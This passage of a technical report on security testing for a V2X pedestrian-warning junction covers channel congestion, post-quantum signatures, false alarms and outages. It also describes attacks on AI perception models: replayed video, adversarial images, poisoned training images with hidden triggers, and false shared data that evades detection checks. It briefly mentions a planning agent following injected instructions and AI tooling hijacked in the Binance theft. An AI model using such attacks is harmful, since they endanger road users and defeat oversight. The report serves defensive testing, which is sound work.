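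*How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) models four causes of lost messages: a signal too weak to sense, a signal too poor to decode, a radio that cannot receive while it is transmitting, and collisions between messages. Distance and buildings strongly affect the first two. The last two depend on how much every system transmits, including the one under test, and a replay cannot adjust them.

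Suppose the channel can carry 400 messages a second and other users already send 350. Warnings about one pedestrian add ten a second, which still fit. If six people cross together and the cabinet sends separate warnings for each, the total rises to 410 a second. In a simple queue, the backlog then grows by ten messages every second, so after two seconds a new warning waits 50 ms, which is the whole radio allowance. A replay of a recording made with one pedestrian would still show almost no delay. Larger messages, such as those with longer signatures, would cause the same problem.

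The replay by Yang, Xu and Yang is limited because it uses a fixed delay for each type of message and leaves out queues. They calculated that the total data, with the large messages averaged over time, exceeded the link's capacity in 34% of frames.

The city can check for this by comparing the number and size of messages in each test run with the recording. If the run produces noticeably more traffic, the replayed delays are probably too short. The city should then use either the radio simulator from its co-simulation, which calculates congestion from the messages actually sent, or real radios with extra transmitters to fill the channel. Replay is still suitable for the junction's quiet hours, when the cabinet sends too few warnings to affect the channel much.

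## Testing with the security controls switched on

Security adds to the load on the radio channel because each warning carries a signature and sometimes a certificate. If testers turn signing off to simplify the radio trials, they will measure a lighter load than the real channel carries. Even when there is no attack, other controls can delay a warning, reject it because a certificate has expired, block it after a false alarm, cut a connection while changing the network's settings, or crash the computer that sends it.

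### Signatures that fill the channel

Vehicle radios currently sign messages with ECDSA. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge these signatures, so NIST has selected three replacements. Roadside equipment can stay in service for 20 years, so a cabinet installed now will probably have to switch to one of them.

In *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether post-quantum signatures fit in a car's radio transmissions. A car broadcasts a short safety message ten times a second. Every fifth message includes the car's full certificate, which contains the key that receivers need to check the signature. The other four carry only an 8-byte reference to the certificate. Under the current industry profile, a transmission can hold at most 2,481 bytes.

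| Signature method | Message with certificate | Message with reference | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (today's) | 301 bytes | 139 bytes | Yes |
| Falcon-512 | 1,735 bytes | 741 bytes | Yes |
| Dilithium-2 | 3,904 bytes | 2,495 bytes | No |
| SPHINCS+ | 8,060 bytes | 7,931 bytes | No |

Dilithium-2 is 14 bytes too long even without the certificate.

The researchers then compared Falcon-512 with ECDSA in a co-simulation of traffic and radio at a four-way junction. The 24 scenarios covered six traffic classes, from 10 to 100 vehicles per kilometre, each with and without a line of sight between sender and receiver. The pass mark was 90% of messages delivered to a roadside receiver.

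With a line of sight, Falcon-512 passed only in the lightest class, where it delivered 92.8%. In the second class, with 20 vehicles per kilometre, it delivered 79.9%. ECDSA delivered about 95% in each of the first three classes and failed in the rest. Without a line of sight, neither method passed in any class.

Message collisions and weak signals need different remedies. A Falcon-512 sender normally occupies four of the channel's ten slots, twice as many as an ECDSA sender, so messages collide more often. From the second class onwards, Falcon-512 fell below 90% even within 100 metres, where the signal is strong, so a better antenna would not help. Without a line of sight, the signal is too weak, and the city would gain more by moving the antenna than by changing the signature.

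Abrar and colleagues conclude that message size matters more than computing time. Their delay figures can't establish this, because they leave out the time spent signing messages and checking signatures. But the conclusion is probably right for Falcon-512. In *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication*, Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues (2026) measured about 2 ms to create a Falcon-512 signature on a commercial vehicle radio unit. The conclusion is wrong for SPHINCS+, since the version in the table took 4.9 seconds to sign on the same unit.

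Delay could be a problem for the junction even if it keeps today's signatures. Delivered messages took about 52 ms on average regardless of signing method, mostly because each sender waits for a reserved time slot that comes every 100 ms. On a radio like the simulated one, about half of the delivered warnings would therefore miss the city's 50 ms limit and count as lost. The city could raise the limit to 100 ms, which leaves room for only three lost warnings, or try to time the camera frames to fit the radio's schedule.

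The simulation's simplifications leave the exact traffic class in which Falcon-512 starts to fail uncertain, but they don't affect the message sizes. The simulation covered one junction and left out retransmissions and a mechanism that breaks up repeated collisions, both of which would probably improve delivery. It also let some messages reserve fewer slots than the profile requires, which favoured Falcon-512.

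Yoshizawa and colleagues propose sending a short mathematical proof in place of the long signature and key. Every message is then 1,644 bytes, whichever replacement is used to sign it, so even Dilithium-2 would fit. However, these smaller messages take longer to process. On the vehicle unit, signing with Falcon-512 and creating the proof took 81 ms, and checking the proof took 11 ms. The junction's budget allows 10 ms for each step, so the scheme would use another 72 ms of the margin and again leave room for only three lost warnings.

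The researchers consider the processing time acceptable because messages leave at least 100 ms apart, which is reasonable for one sender and one receiver. But a car that spends 11 ms checking each message can handle about 90 a second on one processor, enough for nine neighbours that each send ten. Similarly, if the cabinet sends separate warnings for two pedestrians, it needs 162 ms of computing every 100 ms, so the queue never clears. The researchers also acknowledge that the proof system in the experiment isn't quantum-resistant, and they have not found a resistant one that is fast enough.

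### Certificates that expire or arrive late

If the cabinet's certificate expires, every car rejects its warnings, even though the detector, signing module and radio all work normally. Since the cars send nothing back to the cabinet, the city could install a receiver nearby that checks warnings as a car would and raises an alarm when it rejects one.

To test expiry, the city can issue a certificate that lasts ten minutes and keep a dummy in the road as the certificate expires. It should also renew the certificate during a run and repeat the test with a car whose clock is wrong. A car with a fast clock will treat a valid certificate as expired, and one with a slow clock may reject a new certificate as not yet valid.

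Sending the full certificate only in every fifth message creates a less obvious problem. Suppose the cabinet did this, starting with the first warning after someone steps out. A newly arrived car has no stored copy of the certificate, so if the radio loses that first warning, the car can't check the next four. The certificate comes again only with the sixth. One lost message then causes five failures in a row, and the car brakes too late.

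If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, this rule raises the chance of five failures in a row from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The city can avoid the problem by including the certificate in every warning, which adds 162 bytes with ECDSA but 994 with Falcon-512. Falcon-512 also makes the certificate message less reliable because, in the simulation, the radio usually split the message into two parts and sent them in successive turns, and losing either part meant losing the whole message.

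### False alarms that block genuine warnings

Suppose the city puts a filter between the cabinet's computer and its radio, in case someone takes over the computer. The filter wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine messages and blocks the computer for one second after each flag. On a busy afternoon someone is nearly always in the road, so the cabinet sends ten warnings a second almost continuously.

The filter then flags about one message in 1,000, or one every 100 seconds. Each time, it blocks ten warnings in a row, starting with the flagged one. A pedestrian's warning comes too late if the first five warnings after they step out are all blocked. This happens when the first of those five is among the first six of the ten blocked warnings. About six in every 1,009 warnings are in that position, so the warning comes too late for roughly 0.6% of pedestrians, even if the radio loses no messages.

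The length of the block matters more than the single flagged message:

| Block after each false alarm | Messages lost | Pedestrians warned too late |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged message only | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 0.4 seconds | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 1 second | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 5 seconds | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 60 seconds | 37.5% | 37.3% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise all five versions as 99.9% accurate on genuine messages. But the 0.4-second block uses up the allowance of four failures, so a single radio loss just before or after it would make the warning late. The one-second block does less harm on a quiet street. If the cabinet sends nothing until someone steps out, only a false alarm on the first warning makes it late, which happens for 0.1% of pedestrians.

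A false-alarm rate of this size is plausible. *Observability, Not Placement* (Aljumaily, Abd and Alseelawi, 2026) simulated intrusion detectors in a city area with 200 traffic, light and energy sensors. With no attacker present, a detector at the district gateways raised about 54 false alarms an hour. It judged each sensor every ten seconds, so about 0.07% of its decisions were false alarms. A version that also used data from the cloud raised only six an hour and detected attacks about equally well. A small detector on the sensors themselves raised none, but it recognised almost no attacks except flooding.

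Faulty equipment makes false alarms more common. When Aljumaily and colleagues added noise, missing readings and stuck sensors, the gateway detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.43% to 2.27% in runs that also contained attacks. Resetting the alarm thresholds using data from faulty sensors recovered most of the lost performance. If the false-positive rate of the junction's filter also rose fivefold, about 2.9% of pedestrians would get a late warning. The city should therefore measure false alarms with a dirty lens and a poor video link as well as with equipment in good condition.

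The city can first set the filter to record flags without blocking anything. In an hour of continuous warnings, a 0.1% rate should produce about 36 flags. If they come in clusters, the table no longer applies, because one block may follow another. After this test, the city has to repeat it with blocking on, because the log doesn't show how the cabinet behaves when its messages are blocked. Some software responds to a blocked connection by sending more messages, which may trigger the filter again.

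### Address changes in a water plant

Some controls disturb the network on purpose. A moving target defence keeps changing the network addresses of machines, so an intruder's map soon becomes useless. But a message already on its way when an address changes may never arrive.

In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They emulated the network in software, simulated the tanks and chemical dosing in a separate program, and used recorded traffic from the testbed as background load. They did not connect anything to the testbed's pumps or controllers. They tested each defence in 50 runs of 30 minutes, and counted a safety violation when a water level or the acidity was outside its alarm limits in two consecutive readings, one second apart.

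The main comparison was with RL-MTD, an earlier scheme that learns when to change addresses but takes no account of the plant. BALLAST also learns when to change them, but before each change a neural network forecasts the plant's behavior over the next ten seconds. If the forecast comes too close to an alarm limit, BALLAST keeps the current addresses. After a change, the old addresses keep working for about 16 ms so that messages in transit can arrive.

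| Defence | Violations in 50 runs | Packet loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Changes at random times | 18 | 15.3% |
| RL-MTD | 5 | 5.9% |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.08% |
| BALLAST without the physical check | 8 | 7.2% |
| BALLAST without the overlap of addresses | 0 | 11.3% |

In the last row, BALLAST without the overlap lost almost twice as many packets as RL-MTD but still caused no violations, because the losses came when the plant could tolerate them. By contrast, a packet lost while a valve is moving can leave the valve in the wrong position. A tester who judged the two by a limit on average packet loss would have rejected this version of BALLAST and preferred RL-MTD.

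The address changes also set off another security control. The network controller treats messages to unused addresses as probes by an intruder, and a genuine message that arrives just after a change looks the same. Under RL-MTD, the controller wrongly flagged 4.5% of legitimate connections, compared with 0.03% under BALLAST. Testing the address changes and the probe detector separately would have missed these false alarms.

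The evidence for BALLAST itself is weaker than the table suggests. Its designers compared it with their own copy of RL-MTD, which other researchers had developed for a different kind of network. If the two schemes were equally safe, a difference as large as five against none would arise by chance about once in 18 comparisons. The designers also did not test a simple rule that allows changes only when the plant is currently well inside its limits, and they acknowledge that the forecast may add little to such a rule.

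The reason to install BALLAST is that it makes live machines harder for intruders to reach. In a simulated scan, 14.8% of probes reached a live machine with BALLAST, compared with 99.5% when the addresses never changed. The physical results alone give no reason to install it, because there were no violations without a defence either.

Real switches may also behave differently from the emulated ones. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite measurements of six commercial models, two of which slowed to between 12 and 30 updates a second when given a pattern of rules like the one BALLAST uses to overlap addresses. Some switches also confirmed a change up to 400 ms before it took effect, a delay that would use up almost the whole margin at the junction.

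### An update that crashed the computers it protected

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update for its Falcon sensor, a program that detects attacks on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, but it made computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says that no cyberattack was involved and that the company corrected the update after 78 minutes. The correction came too late for computers that had already crashed, but by 29 July about 99% of the sensors were back online.

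CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the product. A definition file listed 21 inputs for one type of detection rule, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as every rule of that type accepted any value for input 21, because the sensor then never tried to read it. The update added new rules, one of which required a particular value for that input. The sensor tried to read the missing input, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

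Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch:

- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value for input 21. The stress test also used a rule that matched everything.
- A validation program checked the new rules against the definition file, which said 21, and approved them.
- Nobody ran the new rules in the sensor itself before release. Earlier rules of the same type had worked in the field.
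- The company did not release the rules in stages, so there was no small first group in which to notice the crashes.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check it. The company also tests every new rule, releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. It says the faulty rules were separate from the sensor's AI models. Even so, if a city's pedestrian detector shared a computer with the sensor, the same fault would stop the detector too.

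The junction could have passed every stage of its test plan on 18 July and lost its warnings the next morning. A spare cabinet in the laboratory would reduce this risk. It would receive each security update first and process recorded video for a few hours before the city installed the update in the street cabinet. During the trial, the street cabinet would have no protection against the newest attacks. For an urgent update, the city might shorten the trial to a restart and ten minutes of video, which would at least catch an immediate crash.

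### Five states for each control

A tester can cover these failures by putting each control into five states. "On" is normal operation. "Off" provides a baseline for comparison. Without it, the violations in the water plant might have looked like pump faults. "Slow" means the control gives the right answer late. "Wrong" usually means it rejects something genuine, since the tests of deliberate attacks cover cases where it accepts something forged. "Unavailable" means it gives no answer.

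| Control | On | Off | Slow | Wrong | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in the cabinet | Current key | Unsigned warnings | 90 ms per signature | Key doesn't match the certificate | Signing module stops |
| Checks in the car | All checks | Car accepts everything | Queue of messages from 50 other cars | Fast clock, so a valid certificate looks expired | Checking software stops |
| Message filter | Blocks | Records only | Holds each warning for 60 ms | Flags a genuine warning and blocks for one second | Filter crashes |
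| Security program on the cabinet's computer | Latest update | Removed | Scan takes processor time from the detector | Quarantines the detector's files | Update crashes the computer |
| Address changes on the video link | Normal schedule | Fixed addresses | New address works after 400 ms | Camera and cabinet use different addresses | Stops halfway through a change |

The tester checks the city's existing limits in every cell. Runs with a control switched off belong in the laboratory or on a closed track. Each run should also cover recovery, because a cabinet that restarts after a crash may send queued old warnings.

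Changing one control at a time takes 21 combinations, one with everything on and four more for each of the five controls. There are 3,125 possible combinations in all. Testing every pair of faults would add 160 to the original 21, and the city can start with pairs that share a cause. For example, a lost time signal may disrupt both the certificate check and the filter, and a crowded street may slow the signing module and fill the car's queue at the same time.

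### Failing open and failing closed

The last column of the matrix involves a design choice. A control that stops working can either let traffic through unchecked (failing open) or stop it (failing closed).

The main argument for failing closed is that an attacker could otherwise get past a control by breaking it. If cars accepted unsigned warnings whenever their checking software crashed, anyone able to crash it could make them brake in front of other traffic. Failing closed also does limited harm at the junction, because a car without warnings still has its own sensors. In the earlier example, losing the warning made a difference only for people who stepped out between 28.8 and 41.25 metres ahead. The harm stays limited only if cars do not rely on the warnings, for example by passing the parked vans faster than they otherwise would.

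The argument for failing open is that faults may be much more common than attacks. Certificates expire on schedule whether or not anyone is attacking the junction, and a control that fails closed removes the protection each time one expires. In a water plant, stopping the control messages may cause the harm the defence was meant to prevent. The CrowdStrike crashes had the same effect as failing closed, because they stopped everything else the computers did, although the sensor was not designed to fail that way.

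Some controls have a safer option between the two. When BALLAST rejects a change, it keeps the current addresses, so the plant goes on working, but the intruder's map stays useful a little longer. This fallback is dangerous if nobody notices it. When Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues made the forecasting model inaccurate, as equipment wear would, BALLAST rejected more changes and the share of probes it detected fell from 94% to 78%. The simulated plant also had five violations, as many as with RL-MTD. A control that falls back needs an alarm and a limit on how long the fallback may last.

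At the junction, the signature check should probably fail closed for hard braking. A car could still respond to an unchecked warning by easing off the accelerator, which would shorten its stopping distance and do little harm if the warning were false. The message filter can fail open, because cars still check the signatures on whatever it lets through. Expired certificates are harder to decide on, because a one-day grace period would cover a late renewal but would also give someone with a stolen key an extra day to use it.

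When a control fails open, protection depends on another control still working. If the city lets its filter fail open because cars check signatures, and a carmaker lets that check fail open because the city has a filter, a fault that stops both will leave the cars unprotected. The carmaker decides how its cars behave, so the city should record each side's choice with the other interface details and test the two failures together.

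The tester also has to measure how long a control takes to fail open or closed, because a control that hangs has done neither yet. Suppose the filter stops responding and the cabinet waits 500 ms before bypassing it. This counts as failing open, but the wait alone exceeds the 413 ms margin, so anyone who steps out as the filter hangs gets a late warning.

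## Testing attacks through to their effect on the whole system

An attacker can succeed without defeating any single control. Suppose the city hires two teams. One tests the pedestrian detector with altered pictures, finds it robust and reports a pass. The other tries to forge a warning, steal the signing key and take over the cabinet, and fails each time. It also finds that an outsider could reach the cable between the camera and the cabinet, but it gives this a low priority because the cable leads to neither the key nor the radio, and it too reports a pass.

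An intruder on that cable could replace the live video with an older recording of an empty road. The detector would classify every frame it received correctly, so a robustness test would find no errors. The cabinet would send no warnings for the cars to check. The first team assumed that the frames came from the camera, and the second team didn't consider how the detector would respond to false frames.

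A deceived model can also issue commands that the network accepts as authentic. If someone shows the camera an image that the detector mistakes for a person, the cabinet signs a warning with its real key, and cars brake. Similarly, a planning agent that follows false instructions in a document uses its own valid password to carry them out.

### From the entry point to the loss

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how they could get in and what they could do. To cover combined attacks, each entry has to continue through the model to a loss. Here are some entries for the junction:

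| Entry point | Constituent system affected | Model effect | Downstream effect | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video cable | City's cabinet | Detector sees an old, empty road | No warning | Car hits a pedestrian |
| Street in front of the camera | City's cabinet | Detector finds a person who isn't there | Genuine signature on a false warning | Crash from behind |
| Supplier's training images | City's cabinet | Detector misses people near a certain pattern | No warning | Car hits a pedestrian |
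| Stolen signing key | Cars | Driving software plans around an invented person | Hard braking | Crash from behind |
| Another car with a valid certificate | Cars that use its data | Driving software sees a vehicle in the wrong place | False or late braking | Crash |

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* helps fill in such a table. It classifies each attack under 12 categories, including the attacker's capability, the attacker's knowledge, the result at the model and the result at the system. The paper started with 9,748 search results and kept 21 papers, after rejecting those that never ran an autonomous vehicle or reported no system-level failure. Twelve of the 21 describe attacks that only change the surroundings or interfere with sensors. Six describe attacks that alter the model's input from inside the system, and three describe attacks that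 corrupt the model or its training data.

The city shouldn't use the taxonomy as a complete checklist. It leaves out attacks on network functions, so it would miss attacks on the radio and the certificates. The junction's main concern is a crash with a pedestrian, which only one of the 21 papers reported, and none covered an attack on a model used for localisation or low-level control. The paper also defines a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's environment, although it includes attacks through malware and training data. The junction's threat model needs to cover all of these.

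The last column defines a successful attack. For the replayed video, the attack succeeds if the car reaches the dummy. The detector's error rate is a poor substitute for this measure. An intruder who hides one pedestrian for half a second alters only five of the 36,000 frames in an hour, which raises the hourly miss rate by about 0.014 percentage points. An intruder who blanks every fifth frame alters 7,200 frames but never causes two failures in a row, so the car still stops unless other failures lengthen the gap in detection.

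The tester also has to start the attack when an attacker would, just as the dummy steps out. For each run with the attack, the tester needs a matching run without it. If the car hits the dummy in both, the attack did not cause the collision.

### A valid signature on a false position

To sign a warning, the cabinet combines the message with its secret key to produce a number, which a car checks using the matching public key. A successful check shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact message. The calculation doesn't use any information about what is actually on the street, so a correctly signed warning passes even if the position it gives is false.

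In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied what a dishonest sender with a valid identity can do to cars that share feature maps. One car sends false data that shifts the apparent position of a nearby vehicle by up to half a metre in each frame. The receiving car's tracker follows the shift and accumulates an error of about 1.4 metres. The software that predicts other vehicles' paths then increases the error to between three and five metres, so a vehicle staying in its lane appears to be cutting in.

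In closed-loop simulation, this made the receiving car brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases, and its speed fell by 52% on average within a second. In another scenario, the false data moved a stopped vehicle out of the car's path. The car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst one it was a tenth of a second from a collision. With so few runs, the true rates could be from about 45% to 90% for false braking and 15% to 70% for late braking. The tests ran on academic driving software, which may lack defences that commercial systems have.

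### Checking one sender against another

Signatures can't detect a false position, so a car has to compare the data with other evidence. Older checks look for objects that appear or vanish, or for large differences across the whole feature map. When Zhang and colleagues set these checks to allow a 5% false alarm rate, the checks caught at most about 13% of the half-metre attacks.

The researchers' own check focuses on objects that could change the car's plan. The check compares what the car detects alone with what it detects using everyone's data. If the two disagree about an object, it compares the senders' data around that object. The check caught 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated recordings, but only about half on recordings from real vehicles. At a 5% false alarm rate, a car that ran the check on one object ten times a second would get a false alarm about every two seconds.

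An attacker who knows about the check may be able to avoid it. In single-frame tests on the simulated data, the full attack succeeded 75% to 94% of the time, and the check caught at least 96% of attempts. A weaker version of the attack succeeded 42% to 68% of the time, but the check caught only 9% to 15% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is not guaranteed to solve the problem. A tester should therefore let attackers adapt to each defence before measuring how well it works.

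*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that doesn't assume any vehicle's data are trustworthy, including the car's own. In each suspicious frame, it divides the vehicles into two groups, combines each group's data separately and compares the results with the last frame that looked sound. The similarity between consecutive frames is normally about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack.

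With five vehicles, two of them malicious, three kinds of attack reduced one system's detection precision from 80.7 to between 10.7 and 17.0 out of 100. The defence raised precision to about 70. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.4, so sharing data was still worthwhile with the defence in place. The defence identified every malicious vehicle, but in one setting it also excluded 6% of the honest ones. Identification took 2.3 to 4.3 frames on average, depending on how many vehicles were malicious. At the junction's ten frames a second, 4.3 frames take 430 ms, which is longer than the 413 ms margin.

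These attacks corrupted the whole picture, which makes them easier to notice than the half-metre shifts. A small shift in one vehicle's position would barely change the similarity between frames. Each accepted frame also becomes the reference for the next, so a slow drift would probably go undetected. The city needs to test any such defence against both kinds of attack.

Cross-checking has a more basic problem at the junction because only the city's camera can see the pavement behind the vans. When it reports a person there, an approaching car has no second view to check the report against. If the car ignored every report it couldn't confirm, it would lose the benefit of the warnings. A second camera would help only if it had its own cable and computer, because one intruder could alter both feeds if they passed through the same cabinet.

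### Attacks on a small physical car

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran attacks on two small research vehicles and reported measurements from the more powerful one. A neural network using one camera steered it along a marked track at 1 to 2 m/s. The researchers ran ten trials of each attack. Every trial had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack. They measured how far the steering departed from its normal value, in the vehicle's own units.

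| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | | |
| Altered steering commands | 0.72 | +2% | −0.3% |
| False camera images | 0.34 | +9% | −0.8% |
| Small image changes, recalculated during the drive | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4% |
| Delayed frames | 0.07 | +1,317% | −75% |
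| Dropped frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |

These results suggest that a security monitor has to watch both the steering and the computer. A monitor of processing time would miss altered commands, because they hardly affected the computer's workload. Delaying frames cut the frame rate by three quarters but hardly affected the steering.

Some of the numbers are less informative than they look. The altered commands had the largest average effect, but the 95% interval for that effect runs from 0.23 to 1.22. For delayed frames, the interval for the change in processing time runs from −1,104% to +3,738%, although the paper marks the result as highly significant. The 3,360% increase occurred because the attack's own calculations ran on the vehicle's computer, so an attacker who ran them elsewhere would not cause it.

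Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure lane departures or collisions, and they acknowledge that steering deviation is only a stand-in for safety. The low speed probably hid some of the danger. If the frame rate falls from 30 a second to 7.5, the car gets a new image every 133 ms. At 1.5 m/s it moves 20 centimetres in that time, but at 15 m/s it moves two metres. They also included no defences in the experiments, and for every attack except the projected lane lines, they assumed the attacker was already inside the vehicle's systems.

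### How attackers reach the AI function

Which attacks deserve the most testing depends partly on how likely an attacker is to gain access to the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, argues that the most likely risks come through cyber access to an AI component's data, model, software or output. It finds that published attacks on AI typically need unimpeded access to the model, and that ordinary security makes such access impractical on deployed Air Force systems. Keeping intruders out is therefore the first priority. The chapter also recognises attacks that need no break-in, such as camouflage, and attacks developed on an accessible model and then used against a protected one.

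Most attacks in the taxonomy assume full knowledge of the model, which supports part of this argument. Twelve of the taxonomy's 21 papers describe attacks from outside the system, but this doesn't refute the claim about likelihood. Researchers choose attacks that interest them, and the taxonomy excludes attacks on network functions.

Shared perception between cars raises a stronger objection. The Air Force can keep its models secret, but anyone who buys a car gets a copy of the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker studies such a copy. Their attack also worked when the receiving car used a different model design, with a success rate of 87.5% in single-frame tests.

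The chapter recommends "zero trust", in which a system keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, even inside its own network. It says this covers "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system. That is too optimistic for cars that share data, because a car with a valid certificate can send false data and still pass every identity check.

### The Binance theft

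On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean state group; North Korea denies responsibility. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account. The attack began in June, when an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance found the software and replaced the device, but the hackers had already obtained information about the engineer's team. They then used fake job interviews, "compromised internal AI tooling" and a way of getting transactions authorised. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked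 on the company's wallets.

How much the AI mattered is open to dispute. It may have mattered little, because fake job interviews and malicious downloads need no AI, and Stone describes a fake recruiter who sends malware as the group's usual way in. But a familiar kind of attack can still depend on one new step, such as a hijacked AI tool, and a cyber range could help to show whether this one did. Testers could repeat the attack on copies of the machines, first with the AI tool's normal permissions and then with the tool removed. If they reached the wallet engineers' devices just as easily without it, the AI made little difference.

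The phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could also mean either that someone deceived the model or that someone took over the software and used its permissions. Limiting what the tool could reach would help in both cases, while a more robust model would help only against deception.

The theft fits the National Academies' view that attackers start with ordinary intrusion, although one case can't establish which route is most likely. The AI tools at Binance helped the intruders reach other systems, whereas the chapter is mainly concerned with intruders using other systems to reach the AI. A tester should therefore include every AI tool in the threat model both as a target and as an entry point.

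### Time to detect, service retained and time to restore

Even a well-protected system will sometimes let an attacker through, so a test should continue after the attack succeeds. It can then measure the time to detect, which runs from the first false input until an alarm reaches a person or device able to respond. It can also measure service retained, which is the share of normal service that continues during the attack, such as the share of pedestrians that cars are still warned about in time. The time to restore runs from the alarm until the system meets all its limits again and the attacker no longer has access.

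The Binance case shows why these definitions need care. The company detected the malicious software on the first device, but the wider campaign continued until the theft in October. In the final step, the hackers moved the money in about 20 minutes, according to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026), so an alarm that took an hour would have been too late.

Recovery also had several end points. EconoTimes reports that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, and Stone reports that withdrawals reopened in stages from 1 November. Binance used its own money to replace the assets, so customers got their service back but most of the loss moved to the company, which a report with only one "recovery time" would not show.

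At the junction, testers have to compare the time to detect an attack with the time to harm. When someone steps out 35 metres ahead of a car, braking must begin within 1,083 ms, so an alarm two seconds after the video becomes false can protect only later pedestrians. Testers also have to count missed attacks separately. If the monitor detects eight attacks after one second each and misses two, the average detection time of one second covers only the eight.

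A stricter alarm threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) assesses its detector on both missed attacks and false alarms, and proves that it misses few attacks when the false data exceed a certain strength. That guarantee doesn't cover weaker attacks, so the city would have to test whether one could still make a car brake.

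Some attacks stay hidden until a trigger appears, such as a pattern that corrupted training images have taught a detector to ignore. The National Academies consider it impossible to test every trigger and recommend simulating such an attack to check whether a separate monitor detects it. The city could do this on a closed track with a deliberately flawed copy of its detector and a second camera as the monitor.

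The city also has to measure what happens after the cabinet detects an attack. If the cabinet stops sending warnings as soon as it detects false video, it may have a short time to detect but retain no service, whereas switching to a second camera may let it retain most of its service. The test should also include the repair, because the cabinet hasn't recovered if it restarts while the intruder is still connected to the cable.

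A stolen signing key takes longer to recover from. The city might give the cabinet a new key within an hour, but cars receive the list of withdrawn certificates only once a week. Until a car gets the new list, it will accept forged warnings signed with the old key, so the time to restore could be seven days. Sending the list daily would reduce that to about one day.

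## Testing fallbacks when many units need them at once

When the city withdraws a cabinet's certificate, every car that passes the junction loses its warnings. A car that falls back on its own sensors needs nothing from anyone else, so a hundred cars can do it as easily as one. A carmaker might instead program its driverless cars so that, when the warnings are missing, they stop before the parked vans and wait for a remote operator's permission to proceed. This would work well on a test track, where one car has an operator to itself, but if a power cut stopped every cabinet in the city, hundreds of cars would wait for the same few operators.

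This is an example of correlated demand, a rise in requests to a shared service because one event affects many units at once. The service may be a team of operators, a radio cell or a server. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time. If they need it independently, about ten need it at any moment, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.2% of the time. If one outside event makes all of them need help together for 1% of the time, the average is still ten, but the service has to handle 1,000 cars at once. The city's interface records should list such services, but a list doesn't show how much demand each can handle.

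### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

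Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a fuller account in January, and the city's transport agency replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). With the power company's times from Smart Cities Dive (2025), they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The power failure begins |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
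| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

Waymo's cars had little trouble for the first few hours, so they might have passed a two-hour drill. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly, perhaps because cars heading to a depot still had to cross dark junctions.

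Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total doesn't measure the backlog.

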